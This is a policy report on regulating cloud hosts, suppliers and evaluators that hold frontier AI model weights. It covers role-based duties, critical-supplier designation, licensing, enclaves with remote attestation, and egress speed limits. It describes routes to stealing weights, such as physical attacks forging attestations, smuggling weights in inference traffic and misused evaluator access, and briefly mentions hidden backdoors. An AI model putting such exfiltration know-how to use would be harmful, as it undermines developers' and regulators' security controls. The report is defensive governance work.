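US nuclear weapons law uses both kinds of trigger, applying some penalties to anyone and others to contractors. Section 148 of the Atomic Energy Act, as published on govinfo, sets penalties for "any person" who breaks its rules on disseminating certain unclassified information. The U.S. Code section *Civil monetary penalties for violations of Department of Energy regulations* instead covers anyone with an Energy Department contract or subcontract, and allows penalties of up to $100,000 for each violation of rules on classified or sensitive information. The department's enforcement policy, which FindLaw reproduces, also covers their suppliers.

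The Energy Department used the contractor provision in 2007, after police found classified documents at the home of a woman who had worked for a subcontractor at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department proposed a $3 million penalty against the University of California, which had managed the laboratory, and a much smaller one against the new manager. A role-based law can therefore make the organization that runs an operation liable for the conduct of its subcontractors' employees.

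For AI, the law could cover anyone who stores weights for a frontier developer, administers the systems they run on, or has access to the weights while testing or repairing those systems. A company that does this work for another holder would also be covered. Both of Larkfield's cloud providers and the incident responder would owe the duty from the day the weights arrived.

The difficulty is deciding how far down the chain of subcontractors the duties should apply. A cloud company hires firms to repair servers, run its staff logins and maintain its cooling, and those firms hire others. If the law covers everyone whose failure could contribute to a theft, it will reach thousands of companies that never handle a model. A better test is whether the subcontractor can read, copy or change the weights, or switch off a control that protects them. This test would cover the login supplier but normally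 not the cooling firm. It would still exclude the people who maintained LiteLLM, the free software library through which hackers attacked the data supplier Mercor, because they handled nothing on a developer's behalf.

### Naming the critical suppliers

Designation lets a regulator name a supplier as critical and supervise it directly. Financial regulators in Europe adopted it because many banks depend on the same few technology companies. A single bank can do little to supervise a cloud provider, and a failure at the provider could stop payments at dozens of banks at once.

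The EU's version is part of the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. To choose critical suppliers, the European Supervisory Authorities (2025), the three EU bodies for banking, insurance and securities markets, collect the registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts. They then assess how important each supplier is to the financial system, which essential functions depend on it, and how easily its customers could replace it. Suppliers that look critical get a formal notice and can contest it before the final decision.

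The European Supervisory Authorities published the first list on 18 November 2025. Their *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) names 19 suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. Pinsent Masons also counts SAP as a cloud provider. Two large data centre operators, Equinix and InterXion, are on the list too.

Each designated supplier gets a Lead Overseer from one of the three bodies, as RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* explains. The overseer can demand information, inspect the supplier's premises and recommend changes. If a supplier refuses to provide information or admit inspectors, the overseer can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. A company with a turnover of $365 billion a year could owe $10 million a day. The recommendations are not binding, but as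 a last resort national authorities can make banks stop using a supplier that ignores a serious risk.

The United Kingdom gives more of the decision to ministers. The Treasury designates "critical third parties", and the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervise them jointly. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* names the first four as Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, all cloud companies. Their designations took effect on 13 July 2026. Five more followed on 17 November, according to Wraight's (2026) *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, and the government expects the total to stay small.

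A designated company in Britain must follow rules on governance, supply chains and other matters, which Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* summarises. It also submits a self-assessment and attends a review meeting every year, as Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* notes. Banks remain responsible for managing the risks from their suppliers.

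American bank regulators can examine a bank's suppliers without first naming them on a public list. The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets a bank's regulator examine certain work that another company does for the bank, as if the bank had done it on its own premises. The bank must notify its regulator of the arrangement within 30 days. The legal trigger is therefore closer to HIPAA's than to DORA's, although regulators then choose which suppliers to examine. Federal Reserve examiners reportedly visited an Amazon facility in Virginia in April 2019. That summer, two members of Congress asked for the three largest cloud companies to be formally designated under a different law, but this does not appear to have happened.

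In the United States, the bank has usually had to pay for failures. In July 2019 Capital One disclosed that an intruder had taken data on about 100 million people in the United States from storage the bank rented from Amazon. The bank had misconfigured a firewall. In 2020 its regulator fined it $80 million and did not fine Amazon.

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle therefore already answer to financial supervisors in both the EU and the UK, but this does little to protect model weights. The UK supervisors can look only at services to the financial sector, so their powers would not cover servers that held only Larkfield's models. DORA concentrates on keeping services running. EU financial firms reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, and Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA* puts the share that began with outside suppliers at about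 29%. Only about 10% of all the incidents concerned cybersecurity, so a regulator could become good at preventing outages without learning much about how to stop theft.

The existing financial lists also omit specialised AI clouds such as CoreWeave, because banks do not depend on them enough. The Atlantic Council thought these companies' security might be less mature. A legislature that copied the lists unchanged would start with the providers that probably need supervision least.

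The regulator would need different criteria for weights. It could collect lists from developers of the third parties that hold their weights, much as DORA's supervisors collect registers of contracts. It could then consider how many frontier models a company holds, how capable they are, and whether a single administrator could access several of them. How easily developers could replace the company would also matter.

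Designation tends to come late. The Bank of England's financial policy committee had monitored the risk from cloud providers since 2018, according to HM Treasury (2024), and in 2021 warned that relying on them could endanger financial stability without more direct oversight. Parliament passed the law in 2023, and the supervisors' rules came into force in January 2025. FCA's *Critical third parties strengthening UK financial services* explains that the rules apply to a company only once its designation takes effect, so they applied to no company for 18 months. The first designations came five years after the warning. The EU moved faster, but its list of designated companies still appeared ten months after DORA took effect.

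Financial regulators may be even slower to designate AI developers. In January 2026 a committee of the UK Parliament recommended designating major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. It later welcomed the first four designations but said the government might also need to consider specific AI firms, as Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* reports. No such firm is among the nine designated so far. In the EU, the supervisors' July statement on frontier AI created no new duties for AI suppliers, as Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* explains. The supervisors instead told banks how to manage the risk, which banks must do largely through contracts.

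### A licence for the holder

Under a licensing law, a company would need government permission before it received any weights. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) suggests separate licences for different stages of a model's life, with Microsoft and OpenAI as an example. Microsoft would need a licence for the data centres where OpenAI trained its models. OpenAI would need one licence to train a model in an approved data centre and another to release it. The regulator could attach security conditions at each stage.

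Smith included the data centre because someone could steal a model during training. A law that checked safety only before release would come too late to prevent such a theft. The case for a licence is stronger for weights than for most other information, because no penalty will bring back a stolen copy. The regulator would also know who the authorised holders were, since each would have applied.

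US law already treats dangerous pathogens in roughly this way. Since the early 2000s, laboratories have had to register with the government and accept inspections in order to hold agents such as anthrax bacteria. In June 2007 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention suspended all such research at Texas A&M University, which had failed to report an infection and several exposures promptly. The university paid $1 million the following year. It could stop its experiments without harming the public, but a cloud company that lost its licence might have to switch off a model that hospitals and businesses used every day. A regulator would therefore hesitate to revoke the licence, and the company would know that.

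Licensing can also protect established companies from competition, because security staff, secure rooms and legal advice cost a small company proportionately more. In a hypothetical case where getting and keeping a licence costs $2 million a year, a host that earns $100 million from AI developers would spend 2% of that revenue on it, while an evaluation firm that earns $4 million would spend half. Smith warned that complicated rules could lock in the dominance of a few powerful firms. The largest cloud providers might welcome a licence that their smaller competitors could not afford.

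The regulator would also need people who could judge applications. Smith noted that expertise in machine learning is concentrated in companies and universities, and the Defense Department's difficulties with contractor assessments show the risk of relying on a small supply of qualified assessors. Some work also cannot wait for approval. If Larkfield discovered a break-in on a Saturday, it would need an incident responder that day, so the law would have to license responders in advance or allow emergency access.

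### How the forms compare

Suppose Larkfield wants to move a model to Cloud C, a new AI cloud, on 1 March. An any-holder or role-based duty would apply as soon as the weights arrived. If the duty covered only critical suppliers on a list the regulator published each November, Cloud C could hold the model unsupervised for eight months. Requiring a licence before the transfer would prevent that gap, but if approval took six months, Larkfield might have a better model before it could move this one.

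| | Any-holder duty | Role-based duty | Designation | Licence for the holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Everyone who gets the information, including forgotten holders | Suppliers and subcontractors that do the listed work | A few named companies | Every company that wants to hold the material |
| Cost | Low for each holder if the duties are simple | Moderate, and repeated along the chain | High for each company, low overall | High, especially for small companies |
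| Speed | Applies on receipt | Applies when the work starts | Slow to begin | Delays access but checks come first |
| Clarity about blame | Poor if several holders have the same file | Good if the law divides the tasks | Mixed, since customers stay responsible | Good, since each licence lists conditions |
| Reach over foreign firms | Weak after the information has gone abroad | Weak without local staff or assets | Depends on which subsidiary runs the service | Strong if developers may supply only licensed holders |

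Under the any-holder duty, blame is hardest to assign when documents leak. If 40 people at six companies have the same security plan and a copy appears online, the regulator may never learn who leaked it. Putting a different mark in each copy can help, but retyping the text removes the marks.

Foreign companies are a problem for all four forms. The DORA list names the European subsidiaries of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, but it lists Bloomberg and IBM under their American parent companies. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reported doubts about how much control European regulators would have over the cloud providers. A subsidiary in Dublin can respond to regulators, but the engineers who run the relevant software may work in Seattle. To secure a local presence, DORA bars EU financial firms from using a critical supplier from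 outside the EU unless the supplier sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of designation. Supervisors can also share information about a supplier that both Britain and the EU have designated, under an agreement described in RegTech Analyst's *UK and EU regulators align on critical third-party oversight*.

An American AI law could reach foreign holders more simply, because most of the weights start with American developers. It could forbid developers to give weights to a company unless that company had accepted the regulator's authority, allowed inspections and appointed a legal representative in the United States. The NRC used a similar condition when it offered aircraft data to suppliers with Japanese and French parent companies. Such a condition works only before the transfer. If a foreign holder later refuses an inspection, the regulator can stop further transfers but may be unable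 to retrieve the copy already abroad.

### Which form suits which holder

**A company that holds weights.** The best starting point is a duty that applies to any company that holds weights, from the first day it holds them. This duty can demand much more than a rule that also binds a translator. The holder should have to notify the regulator within a few days of receiving a copy, which would give the regulator a current list without making anyone wait for approval. The duty should last until the holder has destroyed or returned every copy. Otherwise, Larkfield's incident responder would have been free of it when its contract ended, even though it still had the disk images.

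A licence would better protect the few models whose theft could do the most harm. Requiring one would be reasonable if the regulator had enough experts to decide applications within weeks and could recognise assessments that a company had already passed. Otherwise, a licence would mostly delay new hosts and leave developers with fewer alternatives to the largest clouds.

For a company or person that holds only documents, a light statutory duty on anyone who holds the information makes more sense. Larkfield's auditor and its labelling firm do not need an inspection programme, and contracts can set most of their security requirements. The statutory duty would matter for someone the contracts did not cover, such as a worker at the staffing agency who received a marked list of prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. It should require little more than that the worker keep the list confidential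 and report its loss.

A dominant cloud provider such as Amazon or Microsoft should owe the same role-based duty as any other host, and a regulator should also be able to designate it. Designation would let inspectors examine systems that serve several developers at once, which no single customer can do. To avoid designating companies too late, the law could provisionally designate a company when it first holds weights from, say, three frontier developers, and give it 60 days to object. The threshold of three is arbitrary, and a specialised cloud with one very capable model might deserve attention sooner, so the regulator would also need discretion to designate smaller hosts.

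## Setting rules for cloud providers that host weights

Cloud companies that hold weights are the strongest candidates for a direct legal duty, but legislators need to know when a company's staff could read the weights before deciding what to require of it. One company may store an encrypted file that none of its staff can open, while another runs the model on machines that its engineers administer.

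### A model's route through a host

Larkfield's second host, Cloud B, runs a released model for its own customers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out how to arrange this kind of hosting so that the host never has a readable copy. (Pattern Labs is now called Irregular.)

Larkfield first uploads the weights. The connection is encrypted only as far as Cloud B's servers, so administrators there could read an unencrypted file as soon as it arrived. To prevent this, Larkfield can encrypt the file on its own machines before sending it. Cloud B's staff would then see only a large scrambled file and the time it arrived.

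Cloud companies normally encrypt the files they store, usually with keys they manage themselves. That helps if someone steals a disk from the data centre, but an administrator who can use the keys can still read the files. If only Larkfield has the key, administrators can copy or delete the encrypted file but cannot read it. A thief might keep a copy for years in the hope of stealing the key or breaking the encryption with better computers.

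A machine at Cloud B needs the key to run the model. In an ordinary deployment, a key service releases the key to any server that logs in with the right account, and an administrator who controls that server can copy it from memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this copying. The processor sets aside an enclave, a protected area of memory that the machine's operating system and Cloud B's management software cannot read.

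Larkfield still has to know that it is dealing with a real enclave running the right program, and remote attestation provides signed proof of this. When the enclave starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the software inside, which would change if anyone altered a single character. The enclave also creates a new public and private key pair. The hardware signs a document containing the fingerprint and the public key, and the enclave sends it to the key service. The service verifies the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one Larkfield approved. If the signature is valid and the fingerprints match, the service encrypts the weights' key with the enclave's public key, so that only that enclave can unlock it.

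How well the weights are protected then depends largely on who runs the key service. The cloud company's own service is the most convenient, because it often already supports enclave checks. But Cloud B could technically bypass its service's rules and decrypt the weights. An intruder who took over Larkfield's administrator account at Cloud B could also rewrite the rules to approve a different machine. Larkfield can avoid both problems by running the key service on its own premises, though building a secure one is difficult. For models that need SL4 or SL5 protection, Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that the key service should run inside the enclave, so that the key never leaves it.

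Once the enclave has the key, it decrypts the weights and passes them to the graphics processors (GPUs) that do the arithmetic. Without confidential computing, administrators can copy the weights on the way because, as Cohere's *Security Model* explains, a company that supplies the computers can read anything in their main memory. Confidential computing keeps the weights encrypted on their way to the GPU, which blocks other software from reading its memory.

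Sources differ on whether the weights are encrypted inside the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes them as encrypted there. According to *CloakLM* (2026), the chip controls who may read its memory but leaves the contents unencrypted, because encrypting them would slow every calculation too much. This second account is more specific, and it agrees with *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which calls for tamper protection for accelerator memory because data there is unencrypted during computation.

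The weights may stay loaded for weeks while the model answers requests. Cloud B's administrators can restart, duplicate or reconfigure the machines and see how much data leaves them. They should not be able to read the enclave's memory unless its program has a bug or someone has left it in debug mode.

Cloud B also writes its own serving software, so attestation would prove only that Cloud B's program was running, and that program could contain code to copy the weights. Larkfield would need to read the source code and check that the running version matches it, ideally by building the program independently and comparing the results. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) similarly argues that a customer who wants protection from the cloud provider needs either code it can inspect or its own software.

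When the contract ends, Larkfield has to trust Cloud B's claim that it deleted an ordinary file. If Larkfield used a separate key for Cloud B's copy, it can destroy that key and make every encrypted copy useless, including forgotten backups. Destroying the key does not affect any unencrypted copy that someone took earlier. Larkfield should also withdraw its approval of old versions of the enclave program. Otherwise an attacker could run a still-approved version with a known flaw, receive the key, and use the flaw to extract the weights.

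### How far to rely on enclaves

The main weakness of confidential computing is physical attack, a particular problem for a rule about hosts because they have physical access to the servers. Thiergart and colleagues point out that commercial chipmakers do not design these features to resist such attacks. In October 2025, academic researchers announced TEE.fail, an attack on recent Intel and AMD processors that requires physical access to a server. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they recovered keys that sign attestations. A dishonest host with such a key could pass off an unprotected machine as a secure one. Guards, cameras and limits on who may open a server therefore remain necessary, and only the host or its landlord can provide them.

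Enclaves can fail in other ways. Chips, drivers and the programs inside enclaves have bugs, suppliers can ship hardware that someone has tampered with, and a badly written key service may accept a forged attestation. Thiergart and colleagues add that on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the GPU's memory protection depends on the enclave in the main processor, so a flaw in one can expose the other. Current systems also do not stop an attacker from combining individually approved operations to leak data.

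The slowdown is no longer a strong objection, at least for running models. Asad and Grunseid ran the same workloads on one machine with eight Blackwell GPUs, with the protection on and then off. With careful settings, the protection reduced the output speed of large models by about 1–3%. With standard software, the loss was 30–40%, mainly because the software sent the GPU many small commands, each of which took longer with encryption. Training slowed by 10–13% because the GPUs exchange so much data that must be encrypted. Both researchers work for a company called Confidential.ai, and they measured speed but didn't test whether the protection held. A survey, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), gives similar figures for inference, with a loss of under 7% for a small Llama model and almost none for a larger one.

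On these figures, a regulator could require enclaves for inference at little expense. Requiring them for training is harder to justify for now, because a developer spending $500 million on computing for a training run would need to spend at least another $50 million to make up for the loss.

Experts also regard enclaves as unfinished. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports what more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and civil society thought would do most for AI security. Confidential computing ranked fourth in importance, and developing a new tamper-proof module for weights ranked eighth. The new module would be unnecessary if existing chips were good enough. Some of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security services to developers and could benefit from the recommendations.

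### When hosting counts as holding

A cloud company that stores encrypted weights without the key will probably argue that it does not hold them. American law treats this argument differently depending on the field.

The health privacy law, HIPAA, covers a cloud company that stores encrypted patient records even if its staff can't read them. In October 2016, the Department of Health and Human Services explained that encryption does not stop malicious software from corrupting the records or a flood from destroying them, and the law protects against those harms too. However, if the hospital decides who can read the records, its controls can satisfy some requirements on the cloud company's behalf. The company also usually does not have to report a breach if someone steals properly encrypted records but not the key.

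Under US export law, by contrast, sending or storing unclassified technology abroad has not counted as an export since September 2016 if it stays encrypted from end to end, meaning that nobody between the sender and the intended recipient can decrypt it. The encryption must meet a US government standard or be equally effective, and the owner must not intentionally store the file in Russia or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A company can therefore keep controlled designs on a server in Ireland without a licence. Sharing the decryption key can still require a licence if the person sharing it knows that it will let the recipient read the designs without permission.

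US defence rules are closest to the health rules. A contractor that stores Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI) in the cloud must use a provider that meets the FedRAMP Moderate baseline or its equivalent. This applies even if the contractor encrypts the files, because the Defense Department's guidance has treated encrypted CUI as still being CUI. The provider must also help with incident reports and investigations. Under a department memo released in January 2024, a provider counts as equivalent only if an approved outside assessor finds that it meets every control in the baseline.

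The difference follows from what each law is meant to prevent. Export controls are meant to keep certain information from foreigners, and a foreigner who cannot decrypt a file learns nothing from it. Hospitals also need their records to be accurate and available. For model weights the main concern is theft, and the developer normally has other copies if a host loses one, so the export approach suits stored weights better. However, a stolen model might still be dangerous by the time someone breaks its encryption, whereas a radio design may be worthless by then, so the host should at least have to report a theft of the encrypted file.

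None of this helps a host that runs the model, because the GPU needs the unencrypted weights to compute an answer. Methods for computing with encrypted numbers exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged them too immature for models of this size. Larkfield's lawyers could argue that its enclave at Cloud B is the "intended recipient" and that the weights remain encrypted from end to end until they reach it. This reading of the export rule is reasonable, but it treats a machine in Cloud B's building as though it belonged to Larkfield, and someone with physical access may be able to defeat the enclave. An AI statute should say explicitly that running a model counts as holding its weights.

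The test should be whether the host's staff could get a readable copy of the weights using only systems the host controls. A promise from the host not to look at the weights would not be enough.

| What the host does | How its staff could read the weights | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Stores an encrypted copy; only the developer has the key | By getting the key from the developer | Tell the regulator where the copy is and report any theft |
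| Stores an encrypted copy; the key is in the host's own key service | By bypassing the service's rules | Full security duty |
| Runs the model in an enclave that the developer has verified | By breaking the enclave, most likely through physical access | Full duty, with fewer checks on staff who work only remotely |
| Runs the model without an enclave | By copying the machine's memory | Full duty, and no hosting of the most dangerous models |

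The definition would also need to cover hosts that are not cloud companies. NVIDIA has published a design for running a developer's model on a customer's own premises while the developer keeps control of the weights. A bank that ran a model this way would be a host under the test, even if it considered itself only a customer.

### Whether cloud staff are "insiders"

A security promise that leaves the status of cloud staff unclear can lead to a public argument, as one of Anthropic's did. In November 2025, Anthropic, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced a partnership that would make Claude available in Microsoft's cloud. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, responded the same day with *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*.

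The RSP is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks. At the time, its ASL-3 standard committed Anthropic to strong protection against most would-be thieves, including corporate espionage teams. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all host Claude and compete with Anthropic. Habryka argued that if a senior executive at one of them ordered a theft, the company's staff would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines and could alter the access logs. He gave about a 6% chance that any of the three would consider an attempt worth the risk in the following year. He thought Anthropic had promised protection it could not provide, though he did not call the hosting especially reckless.

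Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every environment where it deployed its models and had made no exceptions for clouds. He later pointed to an amendment of 14 May 2025 that removed "sophisticated insiders" from the standard. The policy defined these as insiders who had, or could request, access to systems that process weights. Anthropic made the change in the same month it first put the standard into effect, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

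Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, agreed that the policy did not cover a theft ordered by a cloud company's executives. He took "insiders" to include people at partner companies with authorised access to the weights, and thought there were fewer of them than insiders at Anthropic. He thought the standard did cover attacks by cloud staff who could reach the machines but had no authorised access to the weights. Habryka estimated that 2,000 to 3,000 people would be sophisticated insiders if the test was access to the machines. He and others he had asked had assumed 50 to 100.

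Habryka has the better argument about the wording. Anthropic's explanation of the amendment, which still appears in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), refers to the "relatively small number of employees" who could steal a model, which does not seem to describe Amazon's data centre staff. Karnofsky's argument about the danger is more persuasive, because Anthropic had written the standard mainly with terrorists and other small groups in mind, and a rival cloud company is unlikely to supply terrorists with stolen weights. Outsiders cannot check Clinton's assurance, because he said he could not discuss particular partnerships.

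Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, commits the company to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections and requires a senior officer to review major contracts, including deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. The policy does not appear to define "insider" or specify which cloud staff the term covers, although Karnofsky had said he would press for a clarification. For more capable models, it recommends security roughly equal to SL4 across the industry. Anthropic does not promise to reach that level on its own, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that some of these recommendations were unilateral commitments in the earlier version.

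A statute could avoid disputes over who counts as an "insider" by not using the word. It could require the host to protect the weights against anyone who can access them in readable form, regardless of employer, and to count those people. If a host reported 40 people and an inspector found 400, the regulator would have a specific violation to act on.

### Slowing the weights on their way out

Enclaves can fail without anyone noticing, so some security specialists also want to limit how quickly data can leave the building. Thiergart and colleagues have developed this idea furthest, in the first draft of a standard from a non-profit task force. They thank security officials from Anthropic, OpenAI and several data centre companies for contributing. The standard is meant for developers whose models can do most of the work of AI research. The most capable states would have strong reasons to steal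 such models.

The draft places weights in "weight enclaves", which are separate networks, each inside a single facility and much larger than the enclave in one processor. They contain all the systems that need direct access to weights, such as those that train and run models. Only software that the developer has tested and signed can run there. The surrounding research network has no connection to the internet. Hardware at the edge of the weight enclave limits how much data can leave per second, and anyone who needs to move more must carry it out on an encrypted disk.

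At one gigabit per second, a thief could copy a one-terabyte model (8 × 10¹² bits) in about 2.2 hours. At one megabit per second, it would take about 93 days. Security staff who would probably miss a two-hour transfer might notice one that lasted three months. Even if they didn't, the developer might have replaced the model by the time the transfer finished.

The draft does not set a fixed speed limit, because the right limit depends on the size of the model and how long the developer wants a theft to take. Engineers can often round weights to a quarter of their original size with a modest loss of quality, which would cut 93 days to 23. A thief with access to four facilities could save as much time by taking a different quarter of the file from each. The limit should therefore assume a compressed copy and account for every site that holds the model.

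This method is much harder to use for a model that serves the public. Suppose 100,000 people are using Larkfield's model at Cloud B at once, and each receives 50 word fragments a second, at about four bytes per fragment. The answers alone need 160 megabits per second. A thief who could hide weights in that traffic could steal a terabyte in about 14 hours. The limit would still rule out the fastest thefts, but the host would also have to look for unusual traffic. Thiergart and colleagues avoid the problem by covering only internal use. They also suggest processing results inside the enclave and sending out only what people need, for instance by removing the model's long reasoning notes from its answers.

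Only whoever controls the network can impose such a limit. Larkfield can set rules for its own account at Cloud B, but Cloud B's administrators run the equipment and could remove those rules. If a law put the whole security duty on Larkfield, Cloud B would control the limit but have no legal obligation to impose it.

### Dividing the work between host and developer

Cloud contracts usually divide security by layer. The provider looks after the buildings, the hardware and the software that separates one customer from another. The customer looks after its own accounts, settings and files, so a developer that leaves a storage folder open to the internet is responsible for that mistake. This arrangement, which the industry calls shared responsibility, gives most jobs to the party best able to do them.

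Contracts work less well where the layers meet. Suppose Cloud B updates the basic software on its machines. The enclaves' fingerprints change, so Larkfield's key service does not release the key and the model goes offline. To get it running again, a Larkfield engineer sets the service to accept any fingerprint from Cloud B. Both companies may have kept to their contract, but attestation no longer protects the weights.

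*Governing Through the Cloud* (Lennart Heim and co-authors, 2024) argues that compute providers, the companies that rent out computing power, should have legal obligations of their own. It proposes four roles for these companies. As a "securer", a provider would safeguard AI systems and the infrastructure they run on. The provider would also keep records for the government, verify what its customers are doing, and act against customers who break the rules.

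Requiring a host to guard weights is easier to justify than requiring it to police its customers. A host already secures its buildings and machines, and nobody else can do it. Policing customers requires watching them, which is harder when enclaves stop the host from reading a model's memory and therefore from seeing what people ask it. Heim and co-authors argue that information providers mostly already have can show whether a customer is training or running a model, and how much computing power the job has used. That would help enforce a rule about large training runs, but it would not reveal that a user was planning a cyberattack. The developer is better placed to look for misuse.

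A reasonable rule would make Cloud B responsible for controlling entry to the building, staff access to the machines and the speed of outbound traffic. Cloud B would also keep logs that its own administrators could not alter without leaving a trace, and notify Larkfield before any update that changed the enclaves' fingerprints. Larkfield would remain responsible for its keys and accounts and for deciding which fingerprints to accept. The regulator could inspect both companies and fine Larkfield if its engineer accepted every fingerprint.

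Cloud companies could fairly object that they might be blamed for a developer's mistakes. The division of tasks should limit that risk, and a host could defend itself by showing that the thief used a valid key that Larkfield had failed to protect. They could also object that a law requiring today's enclaves would soon be outdated. The statute could instead require that nobody at the host be able to get a readable copy of the weights without the developer's help, and let the regulator decide which methods meet that requirement. No method will meet it completely until chips resist physical attack better, so the regulator would have to accept a combination of enclaves and guarded buildings.

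### A market with few hosts

A handful of companies host most frontier models, and financial regulators already oversee a few of them as critical suppliers. Having so few hosts makes inspection easier, but a failure at one could expose several developers' weights.

Different clouds can also share the same flaw. In July 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed a vulnerability in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, software that many AI services use to run programs on GPUs. The Atlantic Council cites it as a flaw that affected customers across clouds, and finds that nobody systematically checks whether a flaw in one cloud also exists in another. In 2024 Microsoft and Google promised to publish identifiers for critical flaws in their cloud services, but each company decides which of its flaws are critical. The government board that investigated a serious 2023 breach of Microsoft's email service was dissolved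 in early 2025. A direct duty on hosts could fill part of this gap by requiring them to tell the regulator, in confidence, about flaws in systems that hold weights, even when the flaws require no action from customers. The regulator could then warn the other hosts.

However, the regulator's threats are less credible when a few providers host most models. An order to stop hosting a popular model would be as hard to carry out as revoking a licence. An order not to accept new models until the provider had corrected a fault would be more credible, because it would hurt the provider without shutting down models already in use.

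Strict rules, like licences, could favour the largest clouds. Exempting newer AI clouds would still be a mistake, because developers short of computing power would then have a reason to send weights to the least protected hosts. It would be better to let a new host start with older or less capable models while it improves its security.

### Weights in other countries

Developers place copies of their models abroad to respond to foreign customers' requests faster, and sometimes because those customers' rules require it. A cloud provider's local subsidiary must then obey local law, which may conflict with an American duty to keep the weights secret.

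The local government might order the subsidiary to hand over data or weaken its protection, and forbid it to tell anyone. In February 2025 Apple withdrew its strongest encryption for cloud backups from British users after the UK government reportedly issued a secret order demanding access. That case concerned personal data, and no government is publicly known to have seized a frontier model this way. If one did, the host might have to break either the local order or the American rule requiring it to report the loss.

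American demands for data held in Europe can also conflict with EU law. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can order a US cloud company to produce data it controls, even if it is stored abroad. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has required cloud providers to take measures against foreign government access to non-personal data held in the EU where that access would conflict with EU or national law. An American inspector who demanded the logs of a data centre in Frankfurt might therefore put its operator in a difficult position, particularly if the logs also contained information about European customers. The American and European governments could solve this by agreeing that European officials will carry out the inspection and share what they find about the weights.

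Keeping the service that issues decryption keys in the United States gives a developer some protection. If a foreign government took over a data centre, the developer could refuse to release any more keys, and the encrypted files there would be of little use. But machines already running the model would still have readable weights in memory, and officials with physical access might be able to extract them. The rule should therefore be stricter about where a host may run a model than about where it may store an encrypted copy. A regulator could permit storage in most countries and limit decryption to those whose governments had agreed to let it inspect the machines. Some foreign customers would then get slower answers from a more distant data centre, and their governments might respond by demanding that American hosts keep the keys in those customers' countries.

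## Giving evaluators and security firms access without leaks

Encryption can stop a cloud company from reading the weights it stores, but an assessor has to see sensitive material to do useful work. An evaluator who tests only the public version of a model learns little about what it could do without its safeguards, and an auditor who reads only published policies can't tell whether staff follow them. But each assessor with deeper access is another possible source of leaks. In April, people reportedly used Claude Mythos Preview without permission, relying partly on the access of someone at an evaluation contractor.

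### What each level of access reveals

In the easiest test to arrange, evaluators use the same interface as ordinary customers. This shows whether the released model's safeguards work, but if the model refuses to help with an attack, evaluators cannot tell whether it would have been able to. They therefore ask for a version without safety training or filters, preferably before release, when a bad result can still change the developer's plans. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that has tested several unreleased models, includes this request in its *Principles and Practices for Model Assessment*.

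*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes deeper forms of access, such as letting an evaluator see the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word fragment. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who can only read answers would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it once. With access to the probabilities, the evaluator can calculate from a single run how likely that answer is.

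The probabilities also reveal part of the model's design. Each full set of scores is a mixture of the same few thousand basic patterns, one for each number in the model's last internal layer. Someone who collects enough sets can count the patterns and learn the layer's size, which developers usually keep secret. A developer can prevent this by allowing the evaluator fewer full sets than there are patterns.

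Ordinary queries would probably miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. An evaluator who can watch and alter the model's internal calculations may find one, but in January 2026 Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried this on a closed model.

| Access | What the assessor can learn | What could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Whether the released safeguards work | Ways around the safeguards |
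| Unreleased or less-guarded model | What the model could do if the safeguards failed | Dangerous answers, or the account itself |
| Probabilities and fine-tuning | Rare behaviour, and how easily retraining removes safeguards | Details of the model's design |
| Internal documents | Whether staff follow the policies, and whether published results are selective | Training methods, security plans and known flaws |
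| Weights and internal calculations | Hidden behaviour that queries miss | The model, if the assessor gets a copy |

Few assessors need all of this. A compliance auditor mostly needs documents and interviews, while someone testing a model's hacking ability may never need to see a security plan.

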